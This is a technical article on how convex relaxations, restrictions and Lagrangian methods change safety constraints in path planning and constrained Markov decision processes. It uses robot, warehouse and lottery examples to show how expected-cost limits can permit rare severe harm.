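# What convex relaxations of safety constraints give up

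## Safety constraints, convex sets and what a relaxation changes

In mathematical optimization, a convex relaxation is an easier problem solved in place of a harder one. Engineers use relaxations and related replacements to plan for machines that must do a job well within safety limits. A rocket must land without hitting the terrain, and a power grid must meet demand without overloading its lines. For many such problems, no known method finds the best safe plan quickly and reliably. A solver can quickly and reliably find an answer to the replacement problem, with a guarantee that the replacement has no better one. Whether that answer is also safe in the original problem, or the best safe answer there, depends on what the replacement changed.

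### Policies, costs and feasible sets

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a decision problem that unfolds over time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A policy specifies which action an agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

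To represent safety, a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost to every step alongside the reward. In the formulation of *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), reward measures how well the agent does its task and cost measures safety, and the problem is to maximize expected reward while keeping expected discounted cost within a fixed limit. The policies that satisfy every limit form the feasible set, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) labels Π_safe. The label overstates safety, because the limits apply to expected costs and a policy in the set can still exceed them in a single run.

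Other safety constraints can restrict every position along a path, as in "the robot never touches the pillar," or limit a probability, as in "the chance of a collision is below one percent." In each case, the problem is to maximize or minimize some quantity while staying inside a feasible set, and its difficulty depends largely on the shape of that set.

### Why convexity matters

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A disk is convex, but the plane with a disk cut out is not, because the segment between two points on opposite sides of the hole crosses the hole. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment between any two points on it. A convex optimization problem minimizes a convex function over a convex set (or maximizes a concave function, which is the negative of a convex one).

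In a convex problem, every local minimum is a global minimum. *Convex Optimization for Trajectory Generation* (Malyuta, Reynolds and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on planning the motion of vehicles, lists the practical benefits. The solver finds the global optimum if any feasible solution exists, and a certificate of infeasibility if none does. Computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the solver doesn't need a good initial guess. General nonconvex methods are not guaranteed to find a solution or to prove that none exists. These benefits matter most where computers are slow and people cannot intervene quickly. The Perseverance rover, for example, landed on Mars in 2021 with a flight computer whose design was 20 years old.

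Safety constraints tend to make the feasible set nonconvex. A robot can stand to the left or right of a pillar, but not halfway between, where the pillar is. Many rocket engines burn unstably at low thrust, so a running engine must stay above a minimum thrust. It may push hard in either of two opposite directions, but the average of the two is zero thrust, which is not allowed. Expected reward and expected cost are also nonconvex in a policy's action probabilities, but a change of variables to occupancy measures (how often the policy visits each state-action pair) removes this nonconvexity.

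### Three operations that share a name

People use "convexify" to mean relaxation, restriction or linearization. These three operations are easiest to compare on a minimization problem, such as finding the shortest safe path.

A convex relaxation enlarges the feasible set until it is convex. The larger set contains every safe path and some unsafe ones, so the length of the relaxed optimum is a lower bound on the length of the shortest safe path. The relaxed solution may violate the original constraint. Diamond, Takapoui and Boyd (2016) point out in *A General System for Heuristic Solution of Convex Problems over Nonconvex Sets* that a relaxed solution that satisfies the original constraint is also optimal for the original problem. According to *General Heuristics for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming* (2017), however, a relaxed solution is generally infeasible in the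 original problem and serves as a starting point for other methods.

If the relaxed set is empty, the original problem has no solution. Adding conditions that every solution to the original problem satisfies can improve the relaxation's bound. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) explains that each such condition shrinks the relaxed set and can only raise the minimum. Even with a better bound, the plan remains unsafe until the relaxed optimum is in the original set.

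A convex restriction, unlike a relaxation, keeps only a convex part of the feasible set. Every solution is safe, so its length is an upper bound on the length of the shortest safe path. But the restriction may exclude that shortest path, and the restricted set may be empty even when the original is not.

Power grid operators face this choice. Lee, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Convex Restriction of Power Flow Feasible Sets*, warn that the solution of a relaxed power-flow problem may be infeasible and put the system's security at risk, whereas a restriction guarantees security. Their restriction requires a known safe operating point to build the set around. They also explain that, for a constraint h(x) ≤ 0, replacing h with a convex function that never exceeds it gives a relaxation, while replacing h with a convex function that never falls below it gives a restriction.

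Linearization replaces a curved constraint h ≤ 0 with its tangent at a chosen point. If h is convex, the tangent lies below it, so linearizing gives a relaxation. If h is concave, the tangent lies above it and gives a restriction. Keeping a point outside a ball is the concave case, with h equal to the radius minus the distance from the center. *Integrating Planning and Predictive Control Using the Path Feasibility Governor* (2025) uses this restriction to place a flat boundary in front of each obstacle and keep the robot on the near side, which is safe but gives up some free space.

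Linearizing the same constraint works less well for a robot arm. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) also linearizes the distance to a spherical obstacle, but an arm's position is a curved function of its configuration. The linearization can therefore overestimate or underestimate the distance, so the result is neither a relaxation nor a restriction. The same is true when some constraints are added and others dropped, as in one of the models of power-line faults in *Geometry of Distance Protection* (2025). Molzahn and Hiskens (2019) note in *A Survey of Relaxations and Approximations of the Power Flow Equations* that such approximations may be accurate under typical conditions but provide neither bounds on the optimum nor proofs of infeasibility. Only a check against the original constraint can show whether a solution is safe. Many planners repeat the linearization at each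 new solution to reduce the error.

### A robot and a disk

For example, a robot must travel from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) without entering a disk of radius 1 centered at the origin. The robot is a single point for now, and it may touch the disk's edge.

The relaxation replaces the free space with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Here the hull is the entire plane, because any point inside the disk is halfway between two points in free space, each two units away in opposite directions. The relaxed problem therefore has no obstacle, and its solution is the straight line, of length 4, half of which runs through the disk.

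The true shortest path looks like a string pulled tight around the disk. *Using Mobile Relays to Strongly Connect a Minimum-Power Network between Terminals* (Bernardini, Biediger and colleagues, 2025) uses the general rule that a shortest path around circular obstacles alternates between straight segments and arcs. Here the robot leaves the start along a tangent that touches the disk at (−1/2, √3/2). The start, this point and the center form a right triangle with hypotenuse 2 and one side 1, so the tangent segment has length √(2² − 1²) = √3. The robot then follows the edge through 60 degrees, an arc of length π/3, and leaves along a second tangent of length √3. The total is 2√3 + π/3, about 4.51, so the relaxed bound is about 11 percent too low.

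No convex condition on the path can rule out the unsafe straight line while allowing both of the shortest safe paths. Those two paths, one over the disk and one under it, are mirror images, so their point-by-point average is the straight line. Any convex condition that allows two paths also allows their average.

A restriction could instead require y ≥ 1 throughout the path. This half-plane is convex, lies entirely in free space, and results from linearizing the disk constraint at the top of the disk, (0, 1). But the robot starts at y = 0, so the restriction excludes its starting position and the problem has no solution. Malyuta and colleagues call this artificial infeasibility, meaning that no plan can satisfy the linearized constraints even though a plan exists that satisfies the original ones.

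A less crude restriction works if the robot travels first in the half-plane x ≤ −1, then in y ≥ 1, then in x ≥ 1, all of which are free of the disk. The shortest path through these regions turns at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and has length 2 + 2√2, about 4.83, which is 7 percent longer than necessary. *Motion Planning around Obstacles with Convex Optimization* (2022) develops this idea at scale, with a graph of convex regions and a program that chooses the regions and the path together. The convex relaxation of that program is very tight in practice, and rounding its solution takes little compute and almost always gives a globally optimal trajectory. So not all relaxations give bounds as useless as the convex hull's. However, "globally optimal" means optimal among paths that stay within the graph's regions. With the three half-planes above, the optimum is 4.83, and no solver can find the path of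 length 4.51.

Another, less visible relaxation can enter the same problem because planning software usually enforces a constraint only at a finite number of waypoints. Malyuta and colleagues note that the path can then violate the constraint between waypoints, though typically only mildly. The violation is severe with waypoints at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), since both points lie on the edge of the disk, which is allowed, but the segment between them crosses its full width. With waypoints 0.2 apart, the path can cut at most about 0.005 into the disk.

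The other is the assumption that the robot has no size. Bernardini and colleagues placed radio relays whose broadcasts had to stay out of circular zones. When they spaced 20 relays evenly along the shortest paths, the paths avoided the zones, but the relays' coverage disks overlapped them. They then started a local solver from these placements, and it moved the relays clear.

### Putting a price on violations

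Another way to loosen a constraint is to keep every policy available and charge for violations. Suppose the problem is to maximize the value V₀(π) over policies π, subject to requirements Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ. (A limit on cost takes this form after a change of sign.) The Lagrangian adds the requirements to the objective, each with a nonnegative weight λᵢ called a multiplier:

L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + Σ λᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ)

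For a policy that meets every requirement, the added terms are zero or positive, so L is at least V₀. The maximum of L over all policies is therefore at least as large as the true constrained optimum, whatever the multipliers. This result is called weak duality, and it does not require convexity. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that minimize this upper bound, and it is convex even when the original problem is not. The duality gap is the difference between the best bound and the true optimum, and strong duality means that this gap is zero.

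A warehouse robot can take a fast route, which earns a reward of 10 but scrapes the shelves twice, or a slow route, which earns 4 with no scrapes. The safety constraint allows at most one scrape per run, so the robot must take the slow route and the optimal reward is 4. With multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is 10 − λ for the fast route and 4 + λ for the slow one. The larger of these two values is smallest at λ = 3, where both equal 7, so the best upper bound is 7 and the duality gap is 7 − 4 = 3.

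Slater's condition is the usual test for strong duality. It holds when some solution satisfies the constraints with room to spare. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) treats it as mild in practice, because designers usually know at least one such policy. The warehouse robot also has one, since the slow route causes no scrapes and the limit is one. Yet the duality gap is 3, because Slater's condition, as Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel state it in *Convex Optimization*, guarantees strong duality for convex problems, and a choice between two separate routes is not convex.

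If the robot tosses a fair coin before each run and the limit applies to the average number of scrapes, it earns 7 and scrapes once on average, and the gap disappears. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that, with bounded rewards and Slater's condition, the gap is zero over the full class of randomized policies, even though the problem is nonconvex in the policy.

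The coin flip changes the rule, though, because the robot scrapes the shelves twice in half of its runs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) similarly notes, for a process with a maximum temperature, that a CMDP keeps the expected constraint cost under a threshold over many episodes but does not prohibit individual violations.

### Four kinds of loss

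A replacement can lose four different things, and some are much easier to notice than others.

A relaxation may give only a bound on the optimal value, without a path that a robot can safely follow. In the disk problem, the relaxed length of 4 is a lower bound on the length of any safe path. Someone who has a safe path of length 4.83 can therefore conclude that it is at most 21 percent longer than the shortest safe path.

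A convex relaxation may produce a solution that violates the original safety constraint, and carrying out that solution does harm. The violation is easy to detect by checking the solution against the original constraint, as long as that constraint is still available.

The constraint's meaning may change, which is harder to catch because the test passes. The coin-tossing robot exactly meets the limit on average scrapes, and its policy is optimal under that limit. The solver's output doesn't show that the rule originally applied to each run.

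The replacement may also exclude safe policies. Sometimes the only effect is a plan that is longer than necessary. In the worst case, the solver finds no plan at all. If the solver was given a relaxation, this proves that the original problem has no solution either. If it was given a restriction such as y ≥ 1, the original problem may still have a solution, and the robot may stop in front of an obstacle it could have gone around. Failing to find a plan is a nuisance for a warehouse robot but dangerous for a rocket that is already descending.

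## How a nonconvex policy problem becomes a linear program

A CMDP is generally nonconvex when written in terms of the probability of each action in each state. Written in terms of visit frequencies, it becomes a linear program, which is a convex optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. This change of variables does not affect which policies are safe.

### Two harmless policies whose average does harm

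A warehouse robot must get past an aisle where people work. At a junction it can enter the aisle (action a) or take a longer route around it. Once in the aisle, it can drive fast (action b) or slowly. Harm occurs only if the robot enters the aisle and then drives fast, so

P(harm) = π(a | junction) × π(b | aisle),

where π(a | junction) is the probability of action a at the junction under policy π.

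Under a careful policy, the robot always enters the aisle and drives slowly there. Under a detour policy, it always takes the longer route. The detour policy prescribes fast driving in the aisle, but the robot never gets there, so both policies are harmless. Averaging their action probabilities state by state gives a policy under which the robot enters the aisle half the time and, once inside, drives fast half the time, so the probability of harm is 1/4. With any limit below 1/4, the safe set contains both policies but not their average, so it is not convex.

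Averaging how often each action occurs gives a different result:

| Action | Careful policy | Detour policy | After averaging action probabilities | After averaging frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the aisle | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Take the longer route | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Drive fast in the aisle | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Drive slowly in the aisle | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the last column, the robot tosses a coin before it sets off, then follows either the careful policy or the detour policy to the end. It never drives fast in the aisle, because neither policy ever makes it do so.

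Nonconvexity doesn't depend on the unreachable aisle in the example. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* shows this with a two-state problem in which an agent loses one unit of utility only if it takes a particular action in both states. One policy takes these actions with probabilities 10/11 and 1/11, and another takes them with probabilities 1/11 and 10/11. Both policies have an expected utility of about 0.92. The policy halfway between them takes each action with probability 1/2 and has an expected utility of 0.75. Requiring an expected utility of at least 0.9 therefore allows both policies but excludes their midpoint.

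### Occupancy measures and flow constraints

The frequencies in the table form an occupancy measure. For a problem with a fixed number of steps, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) defines it as the probability, at each step, that the agent is in state s and takes action a. For a problem that continues indefinitely, Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the discounted frequency

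d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. The expected discounted reward of a policy is Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ), summed over all state-action pairs. Expected cost has the same form, with c(s, a) in place of r(s, a). Both are linear in d, although they involve products of action probabilities when written in terms of the policy.

Not every list of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure. The robot can't drive in the aisle more often than it enters. In general, the frequencies must satisfy one flow constraint for each state s:

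Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′).

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′, a′) from which the agent might arrive in s. The left side is how often the agent is in s, and the right side is how often it starts or arrives there. Together with d ≥ 0, these equations define a polytope, a bounded set with flat faces that is always convex.

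The linear program maximizes Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) over this polytope, subject to Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) × limit for each cost. In *Policy-Based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Ying, Guo and colleagues (2023) credit this formulation to Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999).

### From frequencies back to a policy

A robot needs a rule for choosing actions, so someone must turn the optimal frequencies back into a policy. The method is to divide by the total for each state:

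π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′).

In the last column of the table, the robot is in the aisle half the time and always drives slowly there. The recovered policy therefore enters the aisle with probability 1/2 and prescribes slow driving there with probability 1.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof that this works. Start with any policy, even one that depends on the whole history of the run, and compute its occupancy measure. Dividing by the state totals gives a memoryless policy, in which action probabilities depend only on the current state. The original policy's state frequencies satisfy the equation

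ν = (1 − γ) ρ + γ ν P′,

where ν lists the state frequencies and P′ holds the transition probabilities under the memoryless policy. The memoryless policy's own state frequencies satisfy the same equation. When γ is below 1 the equation has only one solution, so the two policies visit every state equally often and have the same expected reward and costs. By the same argument, every point of the polytope is the occupancy measure of some policy.

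The proof also covers a robot that tosses a coin before setting off to choose which policy to follow. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, list such ensembles among the policies that are not memoryless. A memoryless policy can reproduce the ensemble's state-action frequencies, though the total cost may vary differently from run to run.

For a state that the agent never visits, the formula is 0/0, and any action can be chosen without affecting the model's results. The choice can still be dangerous in a warehouse if the robot enters such a state by mistake. The detour policy has the same occupancy measure as a policy that takes the same route but prescribes slow driving in the aisle. The linear program therefore does not favor the slow version, and if a navigation error puts the robot in the aisle, it may drive fast among people. A designer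 can prescribe safe actions in unvisited states without reducing expected reward, but must do so in a separate step.

Discounting also matters here, because without it the policy recovered from the linear program can violate the cost limit. Suppose a machine has a hot mode, with reward 1 and cost 1 per step, and a cool mode, with reward and cost 0. At each step it can stay in its mode or switch, and its long-run average cost may be at most 0.5. The long-run flow constraints require only that it enter each mode as often as it leaves, so they allow a solution in which it spends half its time staying hot, half staying cool, and never switches. Dividing by the state totals gives the policy "always stay," under which a machine that starts hot stays hot forever and has an average cost of 1, twice the limit.

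*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) describes the general form of this mismatch. Policies that depend only on the current state can reach the interior and corners of the long-run polytope, but may not reach other points on its boundary. Strong duality still holds for the problems the paper studies, where the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states it eventually leaves for good. The machine is one of these problems, and it meets the limit if it switches with the same small probability in each mode.

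### One state, worked in full

The smallest useful CMDP has one state and two actions. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the average cost per step may be at most 0.3. Since the state never changes, the flow constraint reduces to d(risky) + d(safe) = 1. The linear program maximizes d(risky) subject to d(risky) ≤ 0.3, and the optimum is 0.3. The agent takes the risky action 30 percent of the time and earns an average reward of 0.3 per step.

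No policy that always takes the same action does as well. Always taking the risky action breaks the limit, and always taking the safe one earns nothing. Over a long run, an agent could avoid randomness by taking the risky action on three of every ten steps, but it would have to keep count.

For a policy that takes the risky action with probability p, the Lagrangian is

p + λ(0.3 − p) = 0.3λ + (1 − λ)p.

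If λ is below 1, the Lagrangian's maximum is at p = 1 and equals 1 − 0.7λ. If λ is above 1, the maximum is at p = 0 and equals 0.3λ. The smallest of these upper bounds is 0.3, at λ = 1. This equals the true optimum, so the duality gap is zero. The optimal multiplier is also the rate at which the best reward rises with the cost limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 raises the best reward by 0.01. At λ = 1 the Lagrangian is the same for every p, including the unsafe p = 1, so the right multiplier alone does not identify a safe policy.

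### Why the duality gap is zero

A linear program needs the transition probabilities and a variable for every state-action pair. A robot on a 100-by-100 grid with four actions has 40,000 pairs, and adding ten on-off sensor readings to the state raises the number to about 41 million. Grontas and colleagues note that the many constraints make linear programs slow even for fairly small problems. Researchers who train large policies therefore usually search over policies directly, often with a Lagrangian. The zero-duality-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues ensures that the best Lagrangian bound is exact for this direct search too.

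Their proof tracks how the best achievable reward changes as the requirements get stricter. In the notation used earlier, with requirements Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ, the perturbation function is

P(ξ) = the largest V₀(π) among policies with Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ + ξᵢ for every i.

P(0) is the optimum of the original problem. With a single constraint, the maximum of the Lagrangian for a multiplier λ is the height at ξ = 0 of the lowest line of slope −λ that stays on or above the graph of P. This height is an upper bound on P(0).

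The earlier choice between a fast route (reward 10, two scrapes) and a slow one (reward 4, no scrapes) shows how a gap arises. P(0), which allows one scrape, and P(1), which allows none, are both 4, while loosening the limit to two scrapes gives P(−1) = 10. The best line passes through (−1, 10) and (1, 4) with slope −3. Its height at ξ = 0 is 7, which is 3 above P(0), the same gap found earlier. If P were concave, its graph could not fall below the segment between any two of its points, so the best line would touch it at ξ = 0 and there would be no gap.

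If P is concave and Slater's condition holds, the duality gap is zero by a standard result in convex analysis. To prove that P is concave, Paternain and colleagues take two levels of strictness, ξ¹ and ξ², and a weight μ between 0 and 1. If no policy meets the requirements at one of these levels, P is minus infinity there and the concavity inequality holds trivially. Otherwise, let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies at the two levels.

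The next step is to write every value Vᵢ as a weighted sum of visit frequencies, which is an integral here because states and actions are continuous. Bounded rewards make it valid to exchange the infinite sum over time with this integral. The argument then uses Vivek Borkar's 1988 theorem that the set of occupancy measures is convex and compact. So if ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the occupancy measures of π₁ and π₂, the mixture μρ₁ + (1 − μ)ρ₂ is also the occupancy measure of some policy.

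By linearity, this new policy's values are the same mixture of the values of π₁ and π₂. It therefore meets the requirements at level μξ¹ + (1 − μ)ξ² and earns μP(ξ¹) + (1 − μ)P(ξ²). The best policy at that level earns at least as much, so P is concave.

There is a shorter proof when the states and actions are finite. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) writes the CMDP as a linear program and applies linear programming duality directly. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the dual program, which has one variable for each state and one multiplier for each constraint. For fixed multipliers, the best state variables are the optimal values of an ordinary MDP whose reward includes the constraint terms weighted by the multipliers. Solving the dual program therefore finds the best Lagrangian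 bound.

Paternain and colleagues also tried the method on a grid where an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach its goal. The shortest path used the unsafe bridge, which the agent was required to avoid with 99 percent probability. When they maximized the Lagrangian exactly at every step, the measured gap vanished. With a single approximate update per step, it shrank more slowly. In both cases the agent learned to use the safe bridge. The example favors the theorem because a table of action probabilities for every grid cell can represent any memoryless policy.

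### Where a loss can still enter

The change of variables is exact for a discounted CMDP as stated, so it is not a relaxation, a restriction or a linearization. The Lagrangian bound is also exact under the theorem's premises, which are that costs are expected cumulative sums, rewards are bounded, policies may randomize, the policy class is otherwise unrestricted, and Slater's condition holds. If an optimal policy turns out to be unsafe, either a premise has failed or the CMDP did not match what its designer wanted.

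A finite CMDP does not need Slater's condition for strong duality, because it can be written as a linear program. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) and *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) both note that strong duality holds for any feasible linear program. The condition serves mainly to bound the multiplier. According to *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods*, if some policy satisfies the constraint with slack ξ, the optimal multiplier is at most the gap between the optimal reward and that policy's reward, divided by ξ. In the one-state example, always taking the safe action leaves slack 0.3 and earns 0, so the bound is 0.3/0.3 = 1, which equals the multiplier found above.

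Slater's condition fails when a constraint is an absolute prohibition. If the cost limit in the one-state example is 0, no policy can do better than meet it exactly. The gap is still zero, but every multiplier from 1 upward is now optimal. Paternain and colleagues' theorem relies on Slater's condition in continuous problems, so it doesn't cover such a prohibition there. A designer can't get around this by assigning the forbidden outcome an infinite penalty, because rewards must be bounded.

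The proof depends on randomized policies. In the one-state example, the two deterministic policies correspond to two separate points, and every point between them requires a policy that mixes the two actions. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) confirms that the occupancy-measure argument does not carry over to deterministic policies, because their occupancy measures form a nonconvex set. Yet designers may have good reasons to avoid randomization. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions accountability and explainability, with autonomous driving as one example. A neural network with too few parameters causes a similar problem, since it may be unable to represent the policy the proof requires.

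The requirement that costs be expected sums can be partly relaxed. Ying and colleagues prove strong duality for any convex constraint on the occupancy measure, such as a rule that the agent's visit frequencies stay close to a human expert's, provided that Slater's condition holds and the policy class is expressive enough. But their theorem assumes a single discount factor. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a result by Eugene Feinberg (2000) that even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard when there are many constraints, each with a different discount factor.

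The problem also depends on the starting distribution ρ. An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, but a CMDP may not, and a policy that is safe on average over one mix of starting states can be unsafe over another. The same blog post has an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns reward 1 but a safety score of −1, staying on the left earns 0 on both, and starting on the right earns 1 on both. The average safety score must be at least 0. If 60 percent of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right from there with probability 2/3, and the average score is 0.6 × (−2/3) + 0.4 = 0. If every run starts on the left, the same policy has an average score of −2/3, which violates the constraint.

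The cost limit also needs scrutiny, because it constrains only average cost. In the one-state example, the agent takes the risky action on 30 percent of steps whether that action's cost represents a scratched shelf or an injured worker.

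## Limiting average cost in place of forbidding harm

People usually state safety rules about single events. For example, a robot must never hit anyone, must rarely scrape a shelf, and must never carry more than its rated load. A CMDP replaces each rule with a limit on expected cumulative cost. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode (one full run of the task). A policy that costs 100 in one episode out of five and nothing in the rest has an expected cost of 20, so it meets the limit even though each harmful episode costs four times the limit.

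Limiting the average cost is a relaxation of limiting the cost of each episode. If no episode costs more than 25, the average can't exceed 25, but the average can stay below 25 while single episodes go far above it.

### What an average guarantees about a single episode

Markov's inequality gives the only general guarantee. If an episode's cost C cannot be negative, then for any positive amount a,

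P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a.

If the expected cost is at most 25, no more than a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, and no more than 2.5 percent can cost 1,000 or more. The average alone supports no tighter bound, because a policy that costs a with probability 25/a and nothing otherwise averages exactly 25. For costs just above 25, the bound rules out very little. A policy that costs 26 in 25 of every 26 episodes and nothing in the other also averages 25, but it exceeds 25 in 96 percent of episodes.

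A limit on expected cost can express some safety rules exactly. If costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero means that harm has probability zero, so a limit of 0 expresses "never" (though Slater's condition then fails). A limit can also express "rarely" if the designer assigns a cost of 1 when harm first occurs and ends the episode there. The expected undiscounted cost then equals the probability of harm, so a limit of 0.01 allows harm in one episode in a hundred. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) give a reachability constraint, which concerns whether the agent ever enters certain states, as one example of what a CMDP can model.

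The constraint's meaning changes when the limit is positive and costs accumulate or differ in size. A limit of 25 on average cost per episode allows 25 scrapes of cost 1 in every episode, and it equally allows one injury of cost 2,500 in every hundred episodes.

### Harm that comes late

Discounting weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a harm at step 500 is multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. An injury of cost 1,000 at that step adds only 6.6 to the discounted cost, so a policy that injures someone at step 500 of every episode meets a limit of 25. Delaying a harm by 69 steps halves its discounted cost.

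The discount is wrong for a robot whose shift always lasts 1,000 steps. It would be right if each step had a 1 percent chance of ending the episode, because most episodes would then end long before step 500. Chow and colleagues leave costs undiscounted and assume that every episode ends within a fixed time. A designer could also discount only rewards, but the linear program in the previous section relies on a single discount factor for both rewards and costs.

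When the limit is 0, discounting makes no difference in theory, because even a heavily discounted harm leaves the expected cost above 0. In practice, a learning algorithm only estimates expected cost. If its estimates are off by 0.01, it can't distinguish a policy that never does harm from one that causes a harm of cost 1 at step 500.

### Equal frequencies, different episodes

Two policies can have the same occupancy measure but produce very different episodes. In the one-state problem, the risky action costs 1 and the agent may take it on 30 percent of steps. Suppose each episode lasts 100 steps. One policy picks an action before each episode, choosing the risky action with probability 0.3 and the safe action otherwise, and repeats it for the whole episode. A stationary policy, which uses the same action probabilities at every step, takes the risky action with probability 0.3 each time.

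| | Lots drawn before each episode | Stationary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 30 | 30 |
| Standard deviation | 46 | 4.6 |
| Episodes that cost more than 25 | 30% | 84% |
| Episodes that cost more than 50 | 30% | about 0.001% |

If a shelf collapses after more than 50 scrapes, the policy that draws lots brings it down in 30 percent of episodes and the stationary policy almost never does. If an inspector rejects every episode with more than 25 scrapes, the stationary policy does much worse. The linear program can't take either rule into account, because both policies correspond to the same point in its feasible set.

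### Haviv's example

Limiting an average over all runs also makes the right decision in one situation depend on what happens in others. This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming, under which an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it can reach. Haviv (1996) showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that the only optimal policy of a constrained problem may violate this principle.

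Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through the example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. With probability 1/2, the process moves from its starting state into a region it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20 percent of its time in bad states. Otherwise it arrives at a state y, where the agent makes its only decision. Action a earns $10 per step, and action b earns $20 per step with 10 percent of the time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5 percent.

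An agent that starts at y should choose b, since 10 percent is within the limit. But if it starts one step earlier and plans to choose b, its expected share of bad time is (20 + 10)/2 = 15 percent, which is over the limit, so it must plan to choose a. If it then reaches y, it has escaped the bad region but still can't take the better action, because the average includes the harm that would have occurred there.

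Chong and colleagues restore the principle by updating the limit as the process runs. The bad region uses 0.5 × 20 = 10 of the 12.5 percentage points, which leaves 2.5 for the branch to y. That branch has probability 1/2, so the limit at y is 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 percent, and a is optimal under that limit.

The same arithmetic can also loosen a limit. In a second example, a person with a small chance of winning the lottery may be broke at most 30 percent of the time on average. Without a win, saving carefully leaves 10 percentage points of the limit unused. If the chance of winning is 1 in 100, this slack raises the limit after a win to 0.3 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.2, or 1,020 percent of the time. Since no one can be broke more than 100 percent of the time, the limit has no effect after a win, and the optimal policy is to squander the winnings.

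This matters for safety because emergencies are also rare. Suppose a robot's average cost per episode is limited to 25, its ordinary episodes cost 20, and one episode in a thousand is an emergency. The robot can then stay within the limit even if its emergencies cost about 5,000 each on average.

Haviv recommends a sample-path constraint, which requires the long-run average cost to stay within the limit in every run, with probability one. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, had already compared this constraint with a limit on expected average cost. The two constraints are equivalent for some classes of problems, but in many others they allow different policies and have different optima. Ross and Varadarajan's *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) proves that if any policy meets the stricter sample-path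 constraint in a finite problem, some stationary policy comes as close to the optimum as desired. Under the expected-cost limit, there may be no such stationary policy.

A sample-path constraint stops the lottery winner from squandering the money. But no policy satisfies it in Haviv's own example, because half of all runs end in the region with 20 percent bad time whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues therefore propose constraining only the outcomes that a decision can influence. The agent then chooses b from either starting point, and the expected share of bad time over all runs is 15 percent. This is reasonable if the limit is meant to prevent avoidable harm, but not if a regulator permits only 12.5 percent in total.

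For agents that cannot fully observe their state, *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) still constrains expected costs but makes the limits depend on the history so far. Even a constraint on the long-run average cost of every sample path allows a great deal of harm early on, because an agent that spends its first thousand steps in bad states and never returns to them has a long-run average cost of zero.

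### Rules for every run and every step

Stricter formulations remove the averaging. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost of an episode to stay within a budget with probability one. An anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget at every step. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sauté RL* that the two are equivalent when costs cannot be negative, because the running total can never decrease. If costs can be negative, the running total could reach 40 and then fall to 20 by the end of the episode. With a budget of 25, that episode would satisfy the limit on the total but violate the anytime constraint.

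A policy can meet a limit on average cost even if all of its cost comes from a single bad event. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require h(x) ≤ 0 in every state x along the path, where h measures how far a state is outside the safe region. A Lagrangian method then needs a separate multiplier for each state. According to Zhang and colleagues, using a single multiplier for all violations tends to make a policy too cautious in safe regions and leave it unsafe in hazardous ones. They train a neural network to supply the multipliers and add a quadratic penalty to stop them from oscillating.

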